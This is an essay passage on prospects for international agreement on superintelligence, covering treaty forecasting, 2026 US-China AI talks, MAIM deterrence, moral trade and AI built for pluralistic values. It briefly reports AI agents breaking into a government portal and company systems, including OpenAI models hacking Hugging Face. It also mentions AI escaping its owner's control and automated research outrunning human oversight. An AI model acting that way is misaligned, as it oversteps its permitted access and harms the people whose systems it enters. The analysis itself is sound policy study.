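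A better approach is to work out what caused the earlier results and give most weight to cases with the same causes. On that basis, the Baruch Plan is the closest match if leaders expect a superintelligence to obey them, and the Montreal Protocol is closer if they doubt that anyone could control one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what leaders will believe in a few years, which we cannot learn by counting past treaties.

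### Multiplying the stages

A forecaster can also divide the path to an agreement into stages and estimate each one. For example, they might give the United States and China a 0.3 chance of negotiating binding limits on AI. If the two negotiate, the chance that they sign might be 0.5. If they sign, the chance that the other necessary countries join might be 0.5, and the chance that everyone then complies for long enough might be 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5 percent.

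Dividing an event into steps and multiplying their probabilities forces the forecaster to consider each obstacle, but it can go badly wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump an even chance at each one gave him an overall chance of about 2 percent, and he won the nomination the next year. A candidate who clears the early hurdles has shown strengths that help with the later ones, so the later chances should have been higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

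The same mistake is easy to make with an AI treaty. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that something alarms both governments about AI, and a 75 percent chance that nothing does. The table gives the chance that each stage succeeds in each situation, assuming the earlier stages succeeded.

| Stage | Alarmed | Calm | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments negotiate binding limits | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
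| They sign | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The other necessary countries join | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Everyone complies for long enough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All four stages | 0.52 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

The averages for the four stages are the same as before, and multiplying them still gives 4.5 percent. But the true chance in this example is 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.008, or about 14 percent. If the two governments start negotiating, there is a 75 percent chance that they are alarmed, so their chance of signing is 70 percent rather than 50 percent. The forecaster who got 4.5 percent judged the later stages by today's conditions, but if the treaty reached those stages, conditions would probably have changed.

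Early success can also make later stages harder. Two governments may sign quickly because they have made the text too weak to matter, and a country may gain more from racing once all the others have stopped. The number of stages is also partly arbitrary. A pessimist can lower the overall probability by adding stages, while this chain makes the treaty look more likely by leaving out the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. The chain also describes only one route, and American law and chip controls might slow AI substantially without a treaty.

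### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The best current evidence about the opening stage comes from talks between the United States and China. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but little came of it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Despite the earlier Geneva meeting, China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

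About a week after the New York talks, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that name for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's State Council wrote "AI Dialogue" in its announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two statements were otherwise nearly identical, and both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits".

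The leaders of the US and China wanted somewhat different things from the dialogue. Xi spoke of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI" and of keeping AI under human control. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither leader offered to limit his own country's AI companies.

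Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent explained the American aims more fully. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, because their interests would not always coincide. Two days later the governments were still developing the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China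 Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the promise as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only major operations at another. Xi and Joe Biden made a similar but narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

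China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention this promise (reproduced in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It also describes no specific safety mechanism, as *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

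### How much the talks should change the estimate

The talks show that the two governments can agree quickly on something that requires little of them. Bessent's proposal became a joint announcement in about a week, even though each country regards the other as its main rival in AI. The talks also show that the governments will discuss accidents without first agreeing on values, or even on terminology.

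An incident channel between governments is only weak evidence that a binding treaty will follow. Evidence should raise an estimate only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a binding treaty has a 5 percent chance, and a channel is twice as likely to appear if a treaty is coming as otherwise. News of the channel then doubles the odds of a treaty from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises its chance to about 9.5 percent. The real ratio may be lower than two, because a channel also helps governments that plan to keep racing but want to avoid an accidental war.

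Past hotlines support both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But in February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so having a channel did not ensure that the two sides talked.

Other evidence from Shenzhen is discouraging. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared there that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they made no arms-control commitments and gave no timetable for their promised talks on nuclear risks. Leaders can therefore agree about a danger without committing to limits, and their agreement that AI should stay under human control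 may have as little effect.

The two governments' conduct on trade is also evidence of whether they would comply with an AI treaty. China was on track to meet its 2026 pledge to buy soybeans but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China has learned to keep its promises step by step. On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Each government is holding something back as leverage. That makes sense in a trade dispute, but it would be dangerous if they had promised to stop building a superintelligence.

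Small deals might still build trust for larger ones. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could do this. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A definition of "incident" or a first exchange of test results would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

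Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation between the United States and China was unlikely anytime soon, though they saw room for modest steps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

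Words like "unlikely" are hard to compare with a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Roughly 3 to 15 percent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that the necessary countries will join and keep a binding ban over the next five years. The low end assumes that governments stay about as worried as they are now, and the high end allows for a real possibility of greater alarm. A narrower deal between Washington and Beijing, such as shared testing methods or a working incident channel, is much more likely.

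### What an accident might change

In the staged example, about 96 percent of the treaty's total chance comes from the case where both governments are alarmed. Raising the chance of alarm from 25 to 50 percent would raise the treaty's chance from 14 to 26 percent. A serious accident is one of the most likely things to alarm them.

Disasters have sometimes produced agreements quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union kept quiet until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

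After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt a duty to warn others, but they did not adopt a broader convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, eight years after the accident. That convention is weak because it relies on members reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. Governments could easily respond to an AI accident in the same way, and superintelligence might arrive before they agreed on general safety rules.

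AI incidents in 2026 have already partly tested this. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June, and other models broke into companies' systems over the summer. The most visible results were a voluntary accord, a temporary slowdown at some companies and the US-China channel. None of these is a binding international limit, though larger accidents might have larger effects.

People also draw different lessons from the same accident. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council how the company had defended itself. His team had tried to respond using closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked this, so it used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Anyone who agrees with him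 would be less likely to support a treaty that restricts open models.

Rival governments may even see a warning as a trick. Trump initially called fears of AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of scaremongering to help the United States. Alarm can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans spent far more on their own rockets instead of asking for limits. An AI disaster that looked like a rival's attack, or that revealed how powerful a rival's system was, might have the same effect.

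An accident helps most if people have prepared for it. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with limits they can all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check one another's promises, and then build a global alert system. If those methods already existed, frightened leaders could extend them within months. Without them, leaders might turn to other problems before inspectors were ready. Relying on an accident would still be unwise, because one severe enough to persuade every government might also be too severe to recover from.

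### When pessimism comes true

A forecast of whether countries will reach an agreement can change the chance that they do. Officials who think a treaty is hopeless won't make offers that might embarrass them if the talks fail.

The effect can be large in a trust dilemma, such as the earlier example in which each side should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Both sides will race if they believe a forecast of 40 percent and slow down if they believe a forecast of 60 percent, so either forecast can cause the behaviour it predicts.

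In a speech in June 1963, President Kennedy similarly complained that too many people thought peace impossible, and called this a "dangerous, defeatist belief". He also announced new talks on a nuclear test ban, which succeeded within two months. The speech probably helped, but the governments had already agreed to hold the talks, so optimism was not the only cause.

Companies can also use pessimism about stopping the race as an excuse, because if nobody can stop it, no single developer seems responsible for continuing it. Sam Altman weakened that excuse when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. He had earlier written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

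Most pessimistic forecasts probably do little harm. Newspaper columnists expected Stalin to reject the Baruch Plan, but that was not why he rejected it, and a blogger's estimate is unlikely to affect policy in Beijing. A president who declares that rivals will never cooperate has much more influence. False optimism also does harm, because people who expect a treaty may neglect other protections, and governments may celebrate an empty treaty.

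Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by giving two estimates. They might put the chance of a treaty at 3 percent if governments carry on as they are, and 20 percent if both leaders make it a priority. Readers can then see what effort could achieve, which they couldn't tell from a single estimate.

An unlikely agreement can still be worth pursuing. If a treaty would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, a 5 percent chance of getting it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average. This justifies working on the treaty but not relying on it, because there is a 95 percent chance that people would need some other protection.

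## Plans that assume disagreement will last

Some protection might come from plans that leave people's values as they are. Governments could deter one another from racing to develop AI, groups with different moral views could trade, and AI companies could build systems for people who will never agree. These plans all still need some agreement, but usually on a narrower question than what is good.

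### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded. They want governments to build a system of deterrence on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in reply.

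If only one country had a superintelligence, it might design new weapons faster than other countries could respond to them, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to behave well. But the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres, which are hard to hide or protect, so rivals could stop a project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has less to gain from starting one.

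Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by prevention rather than by retaliation, as nuclear deterrence does. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Governments would respond to it in steps, starting with mild measures, so that a rival had several warnings before a serious attack. They would also put data centres far from cities and gradually let each other inspect them. MAIM only has to last for some years, until better inspections can support a more stable arrangement.

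The American and Chinese governments could keep all their present values under this plan. Each would only have to believe that the other might disable its project. But Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that this threat may be too weak. A government that ignores it risks losing only the project it would otherwise have to give up, so it may as well continue.

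A simple example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a government values staying out of the race at 0 points and winning it at 100, and expects rivals to stop its project nine times in ten. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × *L*, where *L* is what the government loses if its rivals stop it, so trying is better than staying out if *L* is below about 11 points. If the government loses only the money it spent, *L* may be below 11, and the threat may not deter it. A more frightening response could raise *L*, but it would also make war more likely.

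The threat can be milder if winning looks less attractive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If a government thought winning was worth only 20 points, because it might lose control of the AI, a loss of just over 2 points would be enough to deter it. Deterrence is therefore easiest when governments already fear superintelligence, and it becomes harder if even one of them expects to control it.

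Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might switch to less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to buy time, but a much weaker defence of it as a way to prevent superintelligence.

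### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the plan's main weakness is that governments can deter only what they can detect. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Research may also be scattered across many laboratories, and a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

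With poor information, a government may miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project, such as a data centre that only runs a national cloud service. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to superintelligence in any year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of years when it is and 10 percent of years when it isn't. An alarm would then be correct only about 32 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 63 percent.

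A leader might attack anyway. With those odds, attacking looks better than waiting if letting a rival win would be more than about twice as bad as attacking needlessly. The rival can work this out too, and may strike first.

Nuclear deterrence made it easier to wait before responding to a warning. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The Soviet Union could risk his being wrong, because its submarines could have retaliated even after a real attack. A country that waits too long to stop a superintelligence may have no way to respond, so its officers would be under more pressure to treat an alarm as real.

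Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, since governments would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that inspections and agreed warnings would make mistakes less likely. They are right about this, but inspections and warnings are the parts of the plan that need cooperation, and Arnold doubts that the tools for checking scattered research will exist in time.

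Better security at AI companies makes stable deterrence between countries harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence is more stable if countries can see each other's progress, can disable each other's projects, and would need a long time to get from a forbidden activity to a dangerous system. Weak security helps with the first two, but it also exposes the models to theft, so Christiano wants the companies to stop and fix it. If they did, countries would see much less of their rivals' progress unless inspectors replaced the spies.

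### Where the red line falls

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the plan's red lines, the limits that provoke a response when crossed, are unclear and hard to monitor. A recursion might also move too fast for rivals to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals long enough. If it didn't, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines.

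Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line between fully automated research and research in which AI only assists people, but that line has become harder to find. By November 2026, AI was already responsible for much of the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic. A company could go from having AI do half of its research to having AI do nearly all of it without crossing the line on any particular day. The people still involved at the end might only be approving plans they no longer understood.

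Vague limits can still deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But AI companies have a great deal to gain from almost fully automated research, while few governments have much to gain from almost destroying the American power grid. The companies will therefore probably work as close to the limit as they dare, where vagueness is most dangerous.

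Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Evidence for one may not support the other. Governments may well try to sabotage each other's projects, as the theory predicts, without reaching the stable balance that its supporters want.

Past sabotage gives some reason for doubt. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into the secret nuclear programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. The attack removed one route to a bomb but encouraged Iraq to choose others that were harder to detect.

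An attack could also lead to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this risk seriously, but notes that an open race would raise it too and does not say which is worse. It also warns that deterrence will probably be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller. Washington and Moscow spent decades developing procedures for managing nuclear risks. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments have nothing comparable for AI more advanced than people. The new US-China incident channel is at most a start toward such procedures.

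The governments involved would have to agree that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, that certain kinds of research lead to it, and that a limited response to such research is self-defence and not the start of a war. These beliefs are factual and strategic, so the governments do not need to agree on values. But they would have to hold these beliefs at about the same time, and a single government that thought an attack meant as a warning was unprovoked could escalate it into a conflict.

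### Trades between moral views

Cooperation is less dangerous than deterrence, and it can work between people who disagree about right and wrong. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farmed animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, although neither has changed the other's mind.

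Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both to Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty. Even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other, they would value the two political gifts together at only a net $500 to their own cause. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is then better if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

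Moral trade becomes more important if people can one day use resources far beyond Earth. Suppose two groups jointly own 100 star systems, ten of which contain living worlds. One group, the conservationists, cares mainly about protecting life, so it places 90 percent of the total value in the ten living systems and 10 percent in the other 90. The second group wants to create as many happy minds as possible and can use any star equally well, so it values each system at 1 percent of the total.

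If the groups split both the living and the lifeless systems equally, each gets 50 percent of what it would get by owning everything. If the conservationists take all ten living systems and the other group takes the 90 lifeless ones, each gets 90 percent, even though they still disagree completely about how the stars should be used.

Two groups with different values can sometimes use the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. If a society could achieve 80 percent of the possible bliss and 80 percent of the possible wisdom, both groups would prefer sharing it to having half the stars each.

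Trade may be harder between people with similar values. Two religious groups may agree that worship matters more than anything else but disagree about which god deserves it. They want the same resources, and nothing they could build would satisfy both, so they may do no better than splitting the resources equally. Either group could probably make a better deal with the conservationists.

Moral trade is rare today, which is some evidence that it is harder than it sounds. In the 2000 and 2004 American elections, websites helped people in different states swap votes. In a close state, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Some of the sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, though a court later ruled that vote swapping was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out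 donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it shut down before making any trades.

Trust is the main practical obstacle, and Ord distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust means believing that the other person is keeping the deal. Victoria can show Paul her donation receipts, but she cannot easily check what he eats. Counterfactual trust means believing that the other person would have acted differently without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's donations don't change what he eats. Even Paul may not know what he would have done.

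MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable and search for trades that people would miss on their own. They may be right, but this helps only after somebody has built a superintelligence that all sides trust. Moral trade is therefore mainly a plan for making good use of that situation, and it does much less to help people reach it safely.

### Threats and concentrated power

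Moral trade can also go badly wrong, because anyone who knows what other people value also knows what to threaten them with. Suppose a third group owns one star system and threatens to fill it with suffering unless the happiness group hands over ten systems. If the happiness group thinks a system full of suffering is 50 times as bad as a happy one is good, it would lose 50 of its 90 points if the threat were carried out, but only 10 by giving in. Giving in looks sensible in this one case, but it shows everyone else that threats work.

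Refusing every threat might discourage people from making them, but some would test whether the refusal was serious, and others might be too reckless to care. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, on views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small share of resources. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, and so lose resources to more ruthless people. Little research on such threats is public, because describing them may encourage people to make them.

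Ordinary extortion is manageable because the police are stronger than the extortionist. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups controlling different parts of the future would all accept a similar legal system, or that such a system would last. A group that is good at making threats would give up an advantage by accepting it.

People would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. In Ord's version of the problem, someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He can say he is only offering a trade. One possible rule is to compare each deal with what would have happened if the parties had never met. By that test, Victoria and Paul both gain, while a vegetarian who pays the new meat-eater gets only what she would have had without him.

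The same rule creates a problem for MAIM, which depends on threats to destroy other countries' AI projects. Its supporters would call this self-defence, since they want to prevent domination, not to demand payment. Governments could ban extortion and still allow deterrence, but they would have to agree on the difference, which they already dispute. The United States calls many of its economic sanctions a defence of international rules, while the sanctioned governments often call them coercion.

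Concentrated power leaves fewer people to trade with. Suppose one person in 1,000 would speak up for a group that everyone else ignores, such as digital minds. If ten people chosen at random controlled the future, the chance that at least one of them held this view would be about 1 percent. With 1,000 people, it would be about 63 percent. The people who end up with the most power over AI will not be a random sample, so the real chance could be higher or lower. But a dictator who doesn't care about digital minds would have no one else in power to bargain with.

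Majority rule does not fully solve the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban something it has little interest in, even if a minority considers it the best thing in the universe. Trade needs a guarantee that minorities may keep and use their share. The original shares also matter, because a group that starts with almost nothing has little to offer. People therefore have to agree on who owns the stars before anyone can trade over them.

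### Goods that everyone values a little

Even people with mostly selfish or unusual goals may share a few moral ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, examines what such people could achieve together. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. People who refuse to pay for it can't be excluded from its benefits.

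In the main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilizations, so anyone acting alone chooses copies. But if they all chose civilizations, each would get a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, and the result would be 1,000 times better by everyone's own standards.

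More generally, suppose *N* people each value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private one. They are all better off if everyone cooperates whenever *N* × *m* is greater than 1. But each person would still do best by keeping their own galaxy while everyone else contributed. Larger groups have more to gain from cooperating, but any single member's choice makes hardly any difference.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation to free-ride, but it is extremely fragile. If each of the million people had a 99.999 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them signed would be about 1 in 22,000. A contract that needed only 900,000 signatures would be less fragile, but each person's signature would matter only if exactly 899,999 others signed, so most people would be tempted to leave the signing to others. With advanced technology, people might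 even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and nobody could expect them to contribute.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour taxation. They want many people to share power, under a government that can make everyone contribute to goods the voters choose. This brings back much of what plans that allow for disagreement were meant to avoid, because people would need at least one shared goal, a government they all obeyed, and a way to stop it from abusing its power.

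The three also mention a stranger way to avoid free-riding. If the universe contains enormous numbers of beings who reason alike, a person who chooses the shared good has evidence that the others will choose it too. Even a dictator might then prefer civilizations to copies. This would need no government, but would depend on decision-makers accepting a disputed theory of rational choice and believing that these distant beings exist.

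The case for moral public goods also relies on people giving more when each dollar does more good. Many people instead seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes. If that continues, making shared goods effectively cheaper would not lead them to give more. People may also prefer narrower projects. If a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone, cooperating with a billion fellow citizens looks ten times better than cooperating with ten billion people. And a popular goal can be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

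Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor count reducing the risk of human extinction as a moral public good, although people also benefit from it personally. Almost everyone wants that risk reduced, but most would prefer that others pay to reduce it.

### AI for people who disagree

A company that builds an AI system has to decide how the system should behave towards people with conflicting values. In an influential 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, instead of trying to identify the one true morality. These principles might come from an overlapping consensus (on human rights, for instance), from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or from voting.

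Gabriel hoped to find principles that most people could endorse. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and treat disagreement as permanent. They think much work on AI safety assumes, without saying so, that rational people would agree given enough time and information. They would rather ask how people can live together despite disagreeing. Societies mostly manage this through courts, elections, customs and compromise, and people often obey a rule they dislike because they accept the process behind it or fear the penalty.

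On this approach, what counts as good behaviour depends on the setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that answers technical questions for a company. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to know more about where they are working and with whom, and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the systems they use, and users, app developers, companies and regulators would share control over the rules. A company could still supply one general model with basic safety limits and let others adapt it.

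A 2025 study by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues supports the complaint that present systems are too uniform. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with answers from 21 leading language models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers did, so a user who asks the same model repeatedly may never see the kind of answer they would like best.

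The public can also help write an AI's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. But the organisers left out statements that divided the main groups of voters, including on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. The organisers found a useful overlapping consensus and postponed the hardest questions, much as the Universal Declaration's drafters did.

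AI may help with some of those questions. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system to write statements on divisive political issues that groups of British people could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The participants had volunteered to look for common ground, so the result may not apply to people who want to defeat each other.

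Allowing communities to choose their own AI's behaviour can leave some of their members unprotected. A religious group might want an AI that discourages women from leaving it, and some of those women might want help to leave. Leibo and colleagues reject the charge that their approach would permit any behaviour. They accept that peaceful disagreement depends on widely shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, and they let communities adapt AI only within broader limits. But somebody has to set those limits. In one of their own examples, the American government enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954, instead of letting each community keep its own rule.

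The approach is weakest where one dangerous system could harm everyone. A community that wants a ruder chatbot affects few outsiders, but one that wants to remove protections against biological weapons affects the whole world. Leibo and colleagues prefer to spread power widely so that no person, company or AI can dominate the rest. That would help against a would-be dictator, but much less when safety depends on the least careful developer, because every additional independent developer makes that problem harder.

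Leibo and colleagues also resist a sharp distinction between facts and opinions, arguing that standards of evidence differ between cultures. This is a reasonable warning against treating one group's habits of argument as universal, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a system is safe. If an AI can escape its owner's control, a community that believes otherwise is wrong, whatever its standards of evidence. Leibo and colleagues do accept that better information can settle some disagreements. To be workable, their approach would have to include disagreements about AI's dangerous abilities among these.

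### The agreement that remains

Each of these plans allows people to keep disagreeing about a great deal, but none works without some common rules.

| Plan | What people can still disagree about | What they must agree on | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Nearly all values | Which AI projects justify a response, and how severe it may be | Governments able to build or disable a superintelligence |
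| Moral trade | What is good | Who owns what at the start, and which threats to forbid | Every group able to make a serious threat |
| Moral public goods | Most of what is good | At least one shared goal, and who may tax people to fund it | Enough people to make the shared goal worth funding |
| AI adapted to different communities | How AI should behave in most settings | Safety limits that no community may remove, and who sets them | Everyone able to build or alter a dangerous system |

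Deterrence needs the fewest parties, perhaps only two or three governments at first, but they would have to judge each other's actions correctly under great pressure. The safety limits on adapted AI would have to bind every capable developer, so this part of the plan is as demanding as a treaty against dangerous AI and probably needs the same inspectors. Plans that tolerate disagreement therefore still need worldwide compliance if a single unsafe developer could endanger everyone, but they leave fewer other questions for people to settle first.

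Agreeing on boundaries can be easier than agreeing on values, but people then tend to dispute what the boundaries cover. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. It ended a religious war without settling which faith was true. But it left out Calvinists, and the two sides disputed what should happen to a bishop's lands if he became a Protestant. Both problems contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618. An agreement about AI would raise similar questions, such as how much automated research counts as recursion or whether digital minds can own property.

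People also find it harder to accept the result of a procedure as the stakes rise. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the American presidency under rules that both North and South had followed for decades. Seven slave states declared secession before he took office because they expected his victory to threaten slavery permanently. People usually accept losing an election because they can try again in a few years. A decision about who controls a superintelligence might offer no second chance, so the losers would have much more reason to reject the result.

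A guaranteed minimum for every country, such as its security and a share of the benefits, could make it easier to accept losing the race to build the most powerful AI. Rivals would find this guarantee easiest to negotiate while none of them knew who would win, since each would be insuring itself against defeat. A country sure of its lead would see less reason to offer the guarantee, and the countries behind it would have less reason to believe the offer.

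## Comparing how the plans fail

Rivals may never negotiate that guarantee, a treaty, or the other rules these plans need. Anyone choosing between the plans therefore has to consider both how likely each is to work and where it would leave people if it failed.

A driver choosing a route to the airport faces a small version of this problem. The road over a bridge takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 90 when it is closed, while the ring road always takes 40. If the bridge is open four days in five, the bridge route takes 34 minutes on average. But a driver with only an hour to catch a flight should take the ring road.

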